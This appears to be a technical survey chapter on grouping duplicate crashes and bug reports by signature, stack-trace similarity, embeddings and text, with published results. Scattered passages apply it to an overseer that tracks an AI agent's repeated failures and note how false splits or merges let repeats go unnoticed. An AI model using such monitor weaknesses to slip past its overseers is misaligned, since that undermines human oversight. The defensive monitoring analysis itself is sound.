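### Windows Error Reporting

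*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the first ten years of Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting, which ran on about a billion computers. The system grouped crashes by keys that it computed in two stages.

The first stage took place on the user's computer. The key was mainly the program's name and version, the component that crashed, and the exact position of the crashing instruction within that component. In more than 90% of cases, Microsoft already had enough information about the crash and asked for nothing else. The keys were so specific that, in one sample, 300 million reports fell into 25 million buckets, an average of 12 reports per bucket. A new version of a program also gave an old bug a new key.

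When Microsoft needed more, the user's computer sent a partial copy of the program's memory, and a server worked out which frame to blame. It gave each frame a priority from 0 to 5. Functions that Microsoft considered blameless, such as the standard function for copying memory, got 0. The core of the operating system got 1, most ordinary code got 4, and frames known to have caused an error got 5. The server chose the frame with the highest priority, or the most recent of these if there was a tie. In the example program, it would blame `output`, where the crash occurs, even though the bug is in `format`.

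By 2009 the server had about 500 rules, and programmers were adding roughly one a week. Glerum and colleagues divide the rules into two types. "Expanding" rules create more buckets to keep different bugs apart, and weak ones lead to false merges. "Condensing" rules bring together reports of the same bug, and weak ones lead to false splits.

To estimate false splits, they used crash reports from a test version of Office 2010 that Microsoft employees were trying out. They counted reports that were alone in a bucket and reports in buckets that programmers had traced to the same bug as an earlier bucket.

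| Program | In a second bucket | Alone in a bucket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | 7.7% | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| Excel | 17.2% | 4.4% | 21.6% |
| Word | 19.3% | 8.8% | 28.1% |
| PowerPoint | 30.6% | 6.2% | 36.8% |

Glerum and colleagues assume that every report alone in a bucket is a mistake, because in their experience real bugs always occur more than once. They therefore call the totals an upper bound. The true totals may be higher, because a report counts as being in a second bucket only if a programmer noticed the duplication. Many buckets probably went unexamined, since the least common quarter of the reports was spread over 88% to 93% of all buckets.

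The evidence on false merges is weaker. Whenever programmers improved the server's rules, they reapplied them to stored crashes from the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This moved between 0.01% and 3.66% of a month's crashes to a different bucket. Glerum and colleagues conclude that false merges were much less common than false splits. However, a crash moved only if someone had written a rule that separated it from the others, so the figures omit undiscovered false merges. The two estimates also come from different software, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

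### Nine bugs and 595 keys

Microsoft's estimates relied on programmers noticing mistakes. In its cxxfilt experiment, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* instead used the program's own patches to match crashing inputs to bugs. It then grouped the crashes by a signature computed from their top three stack frames and compared the groups with those bugs.

The 57,142 crashing inputs produced 595 different keys for nine bugs, which is about 66 keys per bug. The results for six of the bugs show how uneven the errors were:

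| Bug | Crashing inputs | Keys | Keys found only with this bug | Keys shared with other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 343 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 119 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Grouping worked perfectly for bug H, whose 568 inputs all shared one key. Bug B had 362 keys, so a developer who treated each key as a separate bug would have greatly overestimated the number of bugs. There were also false merges, with about 16% of the keys covering crashes from more than one bug. Bug G was the worst affected, because both of its inputs shared their keys with other bugs. A developer who kept one crash per key and deleted the rest could easily have thrown away both inputs and never discovered G. Bug F was almost as vulnerable, because it had only one key of its own.

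However, a count of keys can exaggerate false splits. If 30,000 of bug B's inputs had shared one key, two of its inputs picked at random would usually have matched, despite the other 361 keys. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that account for bucket size. Purity is the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their bucket, so false merges lower it. Inverse purity is the share of crashes that are in the bucket holding the most crashes from their bug, so false splits lower it.

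They tested Crashwalk, a tool that computes a hash from the whole stack trace, on about 327,000 crashes from 50 known bugs in 14 programs. Average purity was 98%, but average inverse purity was only 69%. False splits can scatter a bug's crashes widely. In a test of the libxml2 library, a single bug filled 99 buckets, and the largest held just 11% of the crashes. Two other programs had only one bug each, and Crashwalk correctly put all of each program's crashes into one bucket.

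### Keys in a test of AI models

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic et al., 2026) uses signatures to judge AI models while they work. In each of its 77 challenges, built from 43 open-source projects, a model reads a program's source code and writes inputs intended to crash it. After each crash, a checking program reports whether the crash is new or a duplicate of one the model already found. The checking program's job is close to an overseer's, although the model here is trying to produce many different failures rather than avoid them.

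The key is the type of fault plus up to three different function names. The checker removes frames from system libraries and the tools that run the test, then strips argument lists from the remaining names. It runs each input three times and counts the crash only if all three runs fail with the same key.

The three runs are meant to guard against unstable keys, but they don't always work. In one challenge, a model found an input that made the image-processing program ImageMagick call the same four functions in a loop until it ran out of stack memory. The checker accepted it as a new crash. When the model submitted the identical input 21 turns later, the three runs produced two different keys, and the checker rejected it. The same bug produced different keys because the program ran out of memory at different points in the loop, which put different functions at the top of the trace.

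Sheng and colleagues chose a stable key over one that identifies the root cause, because finding the cause of every crash would take too much manual work. They accept that a bug can count more than once if the program reaches it through different functions. To limit the effect, they credit at most three keys per challenge.

Without the limit, the score of Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the three models tested, would be 33% higher. In one challenge, the model's crashes produced 11 different keys. Some of these may have been separate bugs, in which case the model should have received more credit. Nobody traced the crashes to their causes, so the benchmark provides no error rate for its keys.

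### Longer and shorter keys

The example program also shows the effect of keeping more or fewer functions in the key. Suppose another function, `trim`, has a separate bug and damages the text before passing it to `prepare`.

| Functions in the key | Crashes through `f` and `g` (same bug) | Crashes from `format` and `trim` (different bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Match | Match: a false merge |
| 3 | Match | Differ |
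| 4 or more | Differ: a false split | Differ |

Three is the right number of functions to keep here, but another program might need two or six. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, tools often keep three to five.

Two crashes with the same top four functions must also have the same top three, so adding a function to the key can divide a bucket but can never join two. As the key gets longer, the number of false merges can only fall or stay the same, and the number of false splits can only rise or stay the same.

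An extreme method is to compare the entire routes that two runs took through the program. The fuzzer AFL treats a crash as new if the run took a step between two pieces of code that no earlier crashing run had taken, or skipped a step that every earlier crashing run had taken. By this rule, the cxxfilt experiment produced 57,044 "unique" crashes for the nine bugs, almost as many as there were crashing inputs.

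A long key doesn't rule out false merges, because different bugs can produce identical stack traces. Crashwalk's purity was only 84% for the program xmllint, and a longer key could not have helped because Crashwalk already used whole traces. It also spread that program's eight bugs over 825 buckets.

The type of fault is part of this trade-off too. Syzbot is an automated system that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel. *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) credits it and a related project with finding more kernel bugs in three years than people had found in the previous 20. Syzbot's developers made their keys less specific to reduce duplicate reports, as *syzbot reporting less duplicates* (2021) explains. For example, syzbot now groups two kinds of invalid memory access in the same function that it used to separate. The developers based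 the new rules on the duplicates among all the bugs syzbot had reported.

Changing what goes into a key can work better than changing its length. An address that varies on every run separates crashes regardless of cause, so removing it reduces false splits with almost no downside. Replacing an error-handling function with one from further down the trace can prevent a false merge without making the key longer. Developers have to trade false splits against false merges only after making these changes.

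### Which mistake costs more

Microsoft could tolerate some false merges because, as Glerum and colleagues explain, programmers who fixed one of two bugs in a bucket would still see new crash reports from the other. False splits wasted programmers' time and could make a common bug look rare by dividing its reports among several buckets. Programmers sometimes compensated by adding up the reports from every bucket that blamed the same function. Mozilla similarly warns that an overly specific key produces groups so small that nobody is likely to look at them.

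A false merge is worse than a false split for someone searching for security flaws, because deleting apparent duplicates can also delete the only evidence of a bug. Herter and colleagues argue that a missed bug will probably turn up again in a later round of fuzzing, once developers have fixed the others. This is reasonable for common bugs but less so for rare ones. Only two of the crashing inputs for cxxfilt triggered bug G, and no single run of the fuzzers found all nine bugs. A false split makes people examine the same bug again, which would take a lot of time if one bug had 362 keys.

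False splits can lead researchers comparing two fuzzers to the wrong conclusion. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* compared AFL with a modified version called AFLFast. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was about 1 in 10 billion. When the researchers counted actual bugs, AFLFast was only slightly ahead, and the probability was 6.6%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

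An agent stopped by a false merge may never try that approach again, so an overseer can't rely on getting another chance to see it, as Microsoft could with further crash reports. A false split often does less harm, because the overseer can still catch the next attempt. But if every attempt gets a new key, as happened with hundreds of the inputs for bug B, the overseer will never notice the repetition.

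## Grouping crashes by comparing whole stack traces

Two signatures either match or don't, so one extra function near the top of a trace can change the signature and make an old crash look new. Programs that compare whole traces score how similar each pair is, usually from 0 to 1, so an extra function lowers the score without ruling out a match. However, someone has to decide how much each kind of difference should count and how high two crashes must score to be treated as the same.

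Three crashes of the example program show what such a score has to handle:

| Position | Crash A | Crash B (same bug as A) | Crash C (different bug) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `output` | `output` | `output` |
| 1 | `prepare` | `clean` | `prepare` |
| 2 | `format` | `prepare` | `trim` |
| 3 | `f` | `format` | `f` |
| 4 | `main` | `g` | `main` |
| 5 | | `main` | |

Crash A is the original crash, without the library frame. Crash B comes from a later version of the program, in which `prepare` calls `output` through a new function, `clean`. Crash C comes from the separate bug in `trim`. A key made from the top three functions would correctly separate A from C, but it would also separate A from B.

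### Weighting frames by position

Dang, Wu and colleagues, in *ReBucket* (2012), start from two assumptions about crashes with the same cause. The function to blame is usually near the top of the trace, and functions that appear in both traces are usually at about the same depth. Their program first removes repeated recursive calls and functions that developers consider blameless. It then scores two traces S and T as follows:

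sim(S, T) = (largest total for any L) ÷ (1 + e^(−c) + e^(−2c) + … + e^(−lc))

total for L = sum of e^(−c · min(p, q)) × e^(−o · |p − q|) over the functions in L

L is a list of functions that appear in both traces in the same order. For each function in L, p and q are its positions in the two traces, counting the top frame as 0. The shorter trace has l frames. The setting c controls how quickly a frame's weight falls with depth, and o controls the penalty for matching a function at different depths.

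Suppose c and o are both about 0.69. Each step down the trace then halves a frame's weight, and each step of misalignment halves it again. Crashes A and B share four functions:

| Function | Position in A | Position in B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `output` | 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| `prepare` | 1 | 2 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 |
| `format` | 2 | 3 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 |
| `main` | 4 | 5 | 1/16 × 1/2 = 0.031 |

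The total is 1.406. Dividing by 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32, or 1.969, gives a similarity of 0.71. (The divisor has one more term than the shorter trace has frames, so even two identical five-frame traces would score only 0.98.)

Crashes A and C also share four functions, all at matching depths, and score 0.86. The pair with different bugs therefore scores higher than the pair with the same bug, so any cut-off low enough to group A with B would also group A with C. If o is 0, misalignment is not penalized. The score for A and B then rises to 0.92 while the score for A and C stays at 0.86, and a cut-off of 0.9 would classify both pairs correctly.

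Dang and colleagues' program learns these settings from crashes that developers have already sorted. It tries every combination of c and o from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with cut-offs in steps of 0.01, and keeps the combination that best separates matching pairs of crashes from different ones. To form buckets, it starts with each crash in its own bucket and repeatedly joins the two closest buckets, measuring the distance between them by their least similar members. It stops when the two closest buckets are further apart than the cut-off. Every pair of crashes in a bucket must therefore be within the cut-off, so a chain of near matches cannot put unlike crashes in the same bucket.

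The ReBucket paper tested its method on five Microsoft products, using the earliest 20% of each product's reports for tuning and the rest for testing. Average purity was 92.5% and average inverse purity was 90.7%. Compared with Windows Error Reporting's rules, ReBucket made slightly more false merges and far fewer false splits. For one product, purity fell from 99.2% to 96.9%, but inverse purity rose from 46.6% to 82.8%. One bug in the database program Access had 37 reports, which Windows Error Reporting had spread over ten buckets. ReBucket put 36 of them in one bucket and the other in a bucket by itself.

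The weighting fails when the faulty function is deep in the trace. Two crashes of the drawing program Visio had the same top eleven frames and scored 0.927, but their twelfth frames contained different bugs. Dang and colleagues found such cases in less than 5% of traces.

### Giving rare functions more weight

Crashes A and C score highly because they share `output` and `prepare`. If thousands of unrelated crashes also pass through those two functions, sharing them is weak evidence of a common cause, and the difference between `format` and `trim` is much more informative.

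Vasiliev, Koznov and colleagues (2020), in *TraceSim*, therefore give each frame a weight that depends on both its position and its rarity:

weight = (1 ÷ iᵅ) × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(IDF − γ)))

Here i is the frame's position, counting the top frame as 1. IDF (inverse document frequency) is the logarithm of the total number of stored traces divided by the number that contain the function. A function found in every trace has an IDF of 0, and rarer functions have higher values. The second part of the formula turns the IDF into a number between 0 and 1. As in ReBucket, a program tunes the settings α, β and γ on sorted crashes.

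TraceSim then calculates an edit distance, which is the smallest total needed to turn one trace into the other by inserting, deleting and replacing frames. Inserting or deleting a frame adds its weight to the total, and replacing one adds the weights of both the old and new frames. To get the similarity, TraceSim divides this distance by the total weight of both traces and subtracts the result from 1.

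Turning A into B means inserting `clean` and replacing `f` with `g`. Turning A into C means replacing `format` with `trim`. The scores below assume that α is 1. The second row also assumes a rarity of 0.9 for `format` and `trim` and 0.1 for every other function.

| Weights based on | A and B (same bug) | A and C (different bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Position and rarity | 0.90 | 0.39 |

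Rarity reverses the order and leaves a wide gap in which to place a cut-off.

It also made the largest difference in a test with real crashes from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Vasiliev and colleagues took 6,431 pairs of reports from a year of developers' decisions. In each pair, a developer had compared a new report with one in an existing group. They labeled the pair as duplicates if the developer then added the new report to that group, and as non-duplicates if the developer kept the two apart. They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen duplicate pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-duplicate pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

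TraceSim's AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for ReBucket. TraceSim's fell to 0.76 without the position weights and to 0.69 without the rarity weights. The test pairs were probably harder than usual, because JetBrains' system groups most reports automatically and developers rarely intervene.

*TraceSim* (Muller Rodrigues, Khvorov and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on the same method, replaced the edit distance with a score that rises for matching frames and falls for unmatched ones. The paper points out that ReBucket subtracts nothing for a function that appears in only one of the traces, even if it is rare and near the top. Researchers have since used this version of TraceSim for comparison, rather than the earlier one.

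### Training a model on known duplicates

These formulas treat function names as labels that either match or don't. Al Mamun and colleagues give the example of `ClassA.getUser()` and `ClassB.findUser()`, which could appear in two traces with the same root cause. A person might guess that the functions do similar jobs, but TraceSim would count them as completely different.

Their method, dedupT, uses a language model to compare traces in five steps:

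1. It keeps the top frames of each trace, in order, and replaces punctuation with spaces. Ten frames worked best in their tests.
2. The language model converts these frames into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts that the model treats as similar get similar lists.
3. Before using the model, the researchers adapt it with pairs of traces from reports that people have already sorted. The training moves the embeddings of duplicates closer together and those of different crashes further apart.
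4. A small neural network takes the embeddings of a new report and an old one and calculates a pair score.
5. The score for a bucket is the highest pair score between the new report and any report in that bucket. The program ranks the buckets by this score.

On reports from NetBeans, a programming tool, dedupT needed the adaptation to outperform TraceSim. It ranked the right bucket first for 68.1% of duplicates with the adaptation and 59.7% without it, while TraceSim did so for 62.3%.

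The two pairs of Eclipse reports used earlier to illustrate false merges and false splits show why training might help. In each pair, a small difference near the top precedes a long run of identical frames. The reports from different bugs differ in which editor made the calls just above the 27 shared frames, while the reports from the same bug differ by an extra call just above ten shared frames. A rule based only on position can't identify which difference matters. A model trained on sorted reports could learn that a change of editor usually matters more than an extra step in loading a component.

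Two duplicate reports from NetBeans are even harder to match because they show different errors and share only four frames. The adapted model gave their embeddings a similarity of 0.889, compared with 0.309 for one of the reports and an unrelated crash.

### Ranking old crashes and recognizing new ones

Al Mamun and colleagues evaluated dedupT on reports that people had sorted into buckets. The reports came from Eclipse, NetBeans, the Gnome desktop and the Ubuntu operating system. They trained dedupT on older reports and tested it on about two years of later ones. The percentages below cover only reports that belong in an existing bucket. The AUC measures how well the top bucket's score separates those reports from new crashes.

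| Reports from | Method | Right bucket ranked first | Right bucket in top ten | AUC, known or new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetBeans | dedupT | 68.1% | 91.8% | 0.933 |
| | TraceSim | 62.3% | 85.6% | 0.770 |
| Eclipse | dedupT | 72.0% | 90.2% | 0.891 |
| | TraceSim | 68.5% | 85.7% | 0.778 |
| Gnome | dedupT | 67.6% | 84.1% | 0.905 |
| | TraceSim | 64.3% | 82.3% | 0.718 |
| Ubuntu | dedupT | 74.4% | 86.6% | 0.905 |
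| | TraceSim | 68.6% | 81.8% | 0.773 |

The two methods are fairly close at ranking, but dedupT is much better at recognizing new crashes. These abilities don't always go together. DeepCrash, an earlier method based on neural networks, had the highest AUC on the Gnome reports, at 0.928, but ranked the right bucket first for only 36.5% of duplicates. Al Mamun and colleagues consider this poor ranking a serious weakness, because developers want to find the matching reports. DeepCrash might still be useful to an overseer who only needs to know whether a failure has happened before, not which earlier failure it matches.

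In a second test, one of the researchers used the rankings to sort 100 randomly chosen Eclipse reports by hand. The researcher checked up to ten buckets for each report, comparing errors and the top ten frames, without knowing which method had produced the ranking.

| | dedupT | TraceSim |
|---|---|---|
| Right bucket ranked first | 75 | 59 |
| Right bucket missing from the top ten | 9 | 17 |
| Researcher accepted a bucket | 93 | 84 |
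| Accepted bucket was right | 89 | 77 |
| Average time per report | 72 seconds | 103 seconds |

The researcher accepted four wrong buckets with dedupT and seven with TraceSim. Some of these may have been reasonable matches that the original developers had missed. In nine cases, dedupT's top ten didn't include the right bucket. In eight of those, its first suggestion was still tempting because it had the same type of error as the new report.

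The study's only judge was one of dedupT's designers, so other people's times and decisions could differ. More importantly for an overseer, a correct bucket existed for all 100 reports, so the study doesn't show how often a person using these rankings would wrongly match a new kind of crash to an old one.

### One close match or the whole bucket

dedupT judges a bucket by its closest report, as most methods do. A mistake can then spread. If someone puts a crash in the wrong bucket, later crashes that resemble it will go there too, even if they are unlike everything else in the bucket. ReBucket avoids this by requiring a match with every member, but it can reject a genuine duplicate because of one unusual report.

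Karasov, Khvorov and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregation of Stack Trace Similarities for Crash Report Deduplication*, describe a NetBeans crash whose closest match was in the wrong group. That match had a similarity of 4,211, on a scale with no fixed maximum, and the closest match in the correct group had 4,044. Choosing the group with the highest similarity therefore misplaced the crash, even though the other reports in that group were much less similar to it.

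They combined all the similarities within a group with the times of its reports, giving more weight to recent ones. This raised the share of crashes for which the right group ranked first by 8 to 15 percentage points on NetBeans and by 2 to 8 points on JetBrains' own reports, depending on the method used to score pairs. Using several of the closest reports but ignoring their times gained at most 4 points, so much of the improvement probably came from timing. NetBeans groups also had only 1.3 reports on average, so a group often had only one report to compare.

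Mistakes can't spread through groups in this way if an agent's overseer compares each new failure directly with every earlier one.

### Clustering without sorted examples

dedupT needs thousands of reports that people have already sorted. Herter and colleagues designed GPTrace for fuzzing, where a developer may have thousands of crashes and no sorted examples. They use a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI and don't adapt it to crashes.

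For each crash, GPTrace collects the full stack trace, a shorter version without function arguments, and a report from AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors. It embeds each one separately, scales the three embeddings to the same length and adds them, so a feature that appears in more than one source counts for more. A clustering program then looks for dense groups of these combined embeddings and treats each group as one bug.

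The clustering still needs a distance cut-off, below which it doesn't split a group further. GPTrace tries many cut-offs for each program it tests and compares the resulting groups. It favors dense, well-separated groups, then groups that stay the same over a wide range of cut-offs. Among the remaining options, it picks the one with the fewest groups, to save developers work.

Herter and colleagues tested GPTrace on the same 14 programs as Crashwalk, the tool that hashes whole traces. GPTrace matched Crashwalk's average purity of 98% and raised average inverse purity from 69% to 94%, so it avoided most of the false splits without making more false merges. It also put the crashes from the libxml2 bug, which Crashwalk had split across groups, into a single group.

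GPTrace did less well on a few programs. For the audio program sox, when reading one type of file, inverse purity was only 56%, almost the same as Crashwalk's. For xmllint, GPTrace divided eight bugs into 22 groups, with a purity of 83% and an inverse purity of 74%. When the researchers switched to either of two other embedding models, all of xmllint's crashes ended up in one group. That result would be useless to a developer, but it scored higher on a combined measure of purity and inverse purity (74% instead of 68%) because one bug caused most of the crashes. Averages like these can therefore be higher for a tool that merges too many crashes.

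The averages may be inflated for two other reasons. Four of the 14 programs had only one bug, so a tool that put every crash in one group would get a perfect score on them. All the programs are also well known, so the embedding models' training data probably included information about them. Results for private or newly written code could be worse.

### When most crashes are new

Between 86.8% and 91.0% of buckets in the Eclipse, NetBeans and Gnome data hold only one report, compared with 7.7% in the Ubuntu data. In the first three datasets, a program that checks whether a crash is new therefore usually has only one example of each earlier bug to compare it with. One trace doesn't show which frames stay the same whenever the bug occurs and which vary.

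If the first report in each bucket counts as new and the rest as duplicates, duplicates make up 15% of reports for Eclipse, 21% for NetBeans, 54% for Gnome and 75% for Ubuntu. More than half of Gnome's reports are duplicates even though almost all of its buckets hold one report, because the large buckets contain so many.

These base rates strongly affect how much a developer can trust a match. Suppose a program recognizes 80% of duplicates and wrongly matches 15% of new crashes to an old bug. These two rates are invented, but the shares of duplicates are real.

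| Per 1,000 reports | Eclipse | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 149 | 750 |
| Duplicates the program recognizes | 119 | 600 |
| New crashes it wrongly matches | 128 | 38 |
| Share of its matches that are real duplicates | 48% | 94% |

About half of the same program's matches would be wrong for Eclipse, compared with 6% for Ubuntu. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a program that labelled every Eclipse crash as new would be right 85% of the time without finding any duplicates.

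The number of earlier reports also matters, because a new crash needs to resemble only one of them to cause a false merge. Suppose an unrelated report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the cut-off, and these chances are independent. A new crash compared with 50,000 old reports would then have a 99% chance of at least one false match. An agent's twentieth attempt, compared with the 19 before it, would have a 0.2% chance. A cut-off strict enough for a large crash database could therefore be needlessly strict for an agent and cause false splits.

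The calculation is less reassuring for an agent, because failures in one run come from the same program and often the same test. Two different failures are therefore much more likely to look alike than two random crashes from a database.

### Choosing the cut-off

A good ranking doesn't settle where the cut-off should be. A ranking compares the buckets for one crash, and some bucket always comes first, even if the crash is new. A cut-off has to work across different crashes, as in this invented example:

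| Crash | Right answer | Score of the top bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belongs in the top bucket | 0.90 |
| 2 | New | 0.80 |
| 3 | Belongs in the top bucket | 0.70 |

The ranking puts the right bucket first for both crashes that have one, but no cut-off can accept crash 3 and still reject crash 2.

dedupT's training penalizes the network based on the difference between the scores of a duplicate pair of crashes and a non-duplicate pair. Adding 10 to every score would leave the penalty unchanged, so a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that two crashes match.

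AUC avoids the problem by summarizing performance across all possible cut-offs. Muller Rodrigues and colleagues chose it partly so they wouldn't have to pick one. It is a fair way to compare methods, but an overseer can't work out from an AUC of 0.9 how many false merges to expect at the cut-off in use.

Fitting a cut-off to crashes that have already been grouped gives an actual error rate if the sample resembles real use. Dang and colleagues fitted theirs to equal numbers of matching and different pairs. The products they studied averaged 1,198 reports in 75 buckets. If the buckets were all the same size, only about 1 in 80 random pairs would match. A cut-off that wrongly accepted 5% of different pairs would look good on the balanced sample, but among random pairs it would produce about four false matches for every true one. ReBucket requires all members of a bucket to match, which probably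 prevents many of these false matches from causing false merges.

It is less clear how well a cut-off fitted to one project works on another. Dang and colleagues report that ReBucket's performance would "drop dramatically" if it used the same settings for every product, but their example sets both c and o to 0, which removes position from the formula. That supports weighting frames by position more than tuning each product separately.

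dedupT provides better evidence that settings don't transfer well, although the setting in question is not a cut-off. For NetBeans, it ranked the right bucket first most often when it kept the full name of each function (68.1%, compared with 61.8% when it kept only the name of the package containing the function). For Eclipse, the package name alone worked much better (72.0%, compared with 61.6%). Both are programming tools written in Java, so even a close resemblance between projects is no guarantee. Changing how much of each name the model receives would also change the scores, and with them the best cut-off.

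A setting can also go out of date within one project. Muller Rodrigues and colleagues expected the crashes to change over time, so they retuned TraceSim before each test period, using a sample that included the 250 most recent duplicates.

An overseer of an agent would usually have to use a cut-off fitted to other programs, because the agent may be working on code that nobody has tested this way, and the run provides no sorted failures to fit one to. GPTrace can choose a cut-off without sorted examples, but it looked for dense groups among an average of about 23,000 crashes per program, and six attempts would be too few for that.

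According to Karasov and colleagues, JetBrains's system assigns a crash to a group automatically only if the highest similarity reaches a threshold. Otherwise, a developer who knows that part of the software picks a group from a ranked list or creates a new one. An overseer could similarly treat only very high scores as repeats and check less certain cases another way, such as by reading what the agent changed.

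## Finding duplicate bug reports by their text

A program writes stack traces, so two crashes from the same bug often produce some identical lines. But many bug reports contain no trace, only one person's description of what went wrong. *An Approach to Detecting Duplicate Bug Reports* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) quotes two reports of the same Firefox bug. One user wrote "After closing Firefox, the process is still running", and another wrote that firefox.exe "doesn't always exit after closing all windows". Both descriptions contain "Firefox" and "after closing", but so do many unrelated Firefox reports.

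In large projects, a triager reads each new bug report and decides what to do with it. A program for finding duplicates usually ranks earlier reports by their similarity to the new one, and the triager checks the first few. An overseer faces a similar problem when an agent rewords an earlier plan.

### Weighting words by rarity

The simplest programs compare the words in two reports. Wang and colleagues describe the usual method. The program removes very common words such as "the" and reduces the rest to their stems, so that "worked" and "working" both become "work". It then gives each word a weight:

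weight = occurrences in the report × log(number of reports ÷ number of reports containing the word)

The second part is the same measure of rarity that TraceSim uses for functions. The similarity of reports A and B depends on the weights of the words they share:

similarity = sum of aᵢ × bᵢ ÷ (√(sum of aᵢ²) × √(sum of bᵢ²))

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of word i in the two reports, and a word missing from a report has a weight of 0. Identical reports score 1, and reports with no words in common score 0.

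Suppose a user of the file-reading program with the faulty tokenizer reports "Import fails on file without trailing newline". The tracker, the database of bug reports, already holds 1,000 reports, including these three:

| Earlier report | Same bug? | Words shared | Similarity, equal weights | Similarity, weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trailing newline missing, record lost" | Yes | trailing, newline | 0.40 | 0.82 |
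| "Import fails on file with accents" | No | import, fail, file | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| "Last customer isn't on the list" | Yes | none | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores use assumed report counts of 500 each for "import" and "file", 200 for "fail", 100 each for "missing", "record" and "lost", and 10 each for "trailing", "newline" and "accent". Giving rarer words more weight ranks the first report above the second, but no choice of weights can help with the third.

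Giving extra weight to words in the title often helps, because a long description contains irrelevant details as well as useful ones. Wang and colleagues got slightly better results by counting title words twice, as an earlier study had suggested. *A Replicated Study on Duplicate Detection* (2014) got its best results on Android reports by giving the title three times the weight of the description.

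### Recall rate at k

Researchers usually measure these rankings by the recall rate at k:

recall rate at k = duplicates whose bucket appears in the first k suggestions ÷ all duplicates tested

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Duplicate Bug Report Detection*, illustrate recall rate with four duplicate reports. The right bucket ranks second for one report, fourth for another and eighth for a third, and is missing from the top ten for the last. The recall rate is therefore 0% for the top result, 25% for the top two, 50% for the top five and 75% for the top ten. They stop at ten because developers are unlikely to read further.

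Like dedupT's ranking figures, the recall rate covers only reports that have a match, so a program with a high recall rate can still make many false merges.

Runeson, Alexandersson and Nyholm (2007), in *Detection of duplicate defect reports using natural language processing*, tested word comparison on reports from the phone maker Sony Ericsson. They concluded that about two-thirds of the duplicates "can possibly be found" this way. Wang and colleagues cite lower recall rates from the same study, 30% to 42% for lists of 5 to 15 suggestions.

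### Adding product fields and execution traces

A report form often asks for more than a description. REP, a method that later studies use as a standard for comparison, adds up seven scores, each multiplied by its own weight:

- two rarity-weighted comparisons of the text, one using single words and one using pairs of neighboring words
- three scores that are 1 if the reports name the same product, the same component or the same type of report, and 0 otherwise
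- two scores that fall as the priorities or version numbers get further apart, each equal to 1 ÷ (1 + difference)

REP has 19 settings in all, including these weights, and tunes them on reports that people have already sorted.

Most of the benefit comes from the text. On Eclipse reports, Zhang and colleagues measured a recall rate at 10 of 72.1% for the full method. It fell to 57.3% without the description, 61.3% without the title, 69.2% without the component, and 69.8% without the product. The last two figures may understate the value of those fields, because a component is part of a product and removing one field left some of the same information in the other.

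Wang and colleagues added evidence from running the program. They followed the instructions in each report until the error appeared and recorded which functions the program called. They compared these lists the same way they compared words, ignoring how often each function ran. If either the text or the functions matched extremely closely, their tool moved the earlier report up the ranking. Otherwise it ranked the report by the average of the two similarities.

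On Firefox reports, this raised the recall rate at 1 from 43% to 67% and at 10 from 72% to 93%, compared with text alone. The functions help with the two reports about Firefox failing to close, because both runs should go through the same faulty shutdown. In another pair, two users saw the message "document contains no data" on different websites. Their runs probably differed a lot because they loaded different pages, but both reports quote the same message.

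These gains come from only 77 duplicate pairs. The researchers also created the traces themselves, so the traces may be more alike than ones from users' own computers. Collecting traces this way would be too slow for most projects, since someone has to reproduce every report. An agent's overseer has an advantage because the agent's log already contains the commands it ran and their results.

### Learned representations and extracted keywords

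Neural networks can match different words with similar meanings. They turn each report into an embedding and compare the embeddings, much as dedupT does with stack traces. One such network, SABD, also compares each word of one report with the words of the other before it condenses the text into an embedding.

More complex methods have not always done better. Zhang and colleagues tested five research methods on reports from six projects. REP, by then a decade old, had the best recall rates on five of the six projects. On average, its recall rate at 10 was 22.3% higher than SABD's in relative terms. SABD did better on VS Code, whose tracker provided about 9,000 duplicate pairs for training, far more than most projects have.

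Zhang, Irsan and colleagues (2023), in *CUPID*, used a language model to improve REP. They rejected the more obvious idea of asking the model whether two reports match, because a new report would need a separate query for every earlier one. Their method, CUPID, instead works in three steps:

1. It selects reports whose descriptions contain web addresses or names with several dots, which often come from code or error messages. These made up about half of the reports from Spark, a data-processing system.
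2. It asks ChatGPT to pick out keywords from the title and description that could help to identify duplicates, and replaces the original text with them.
3. It gives the shortened report to REP, which ranks the earlier reports as usual.

The recall rates at 10 were as follows:

| Reports from | Duplicates tested | SABD | REP | CUPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 81 | 33.1% | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| Hadoop | 92 | 41.1% | 60.9% | 63.7% |
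| Kibana | 184 | 55.5% | 62.0% | 65.4% |

CUPID performed best on all three projects, but there were so few duplicates that its lead over REP amounts to about four extra reports for Spark, three for Hadoop and six for Kibana. On Spark, choosing keywords with a simple formula based on rarity put the right bucket first more often than choosing them with ChatGPT (38.3% against 36.0%), although ChatGPT more often put the right bucket in the top ten.

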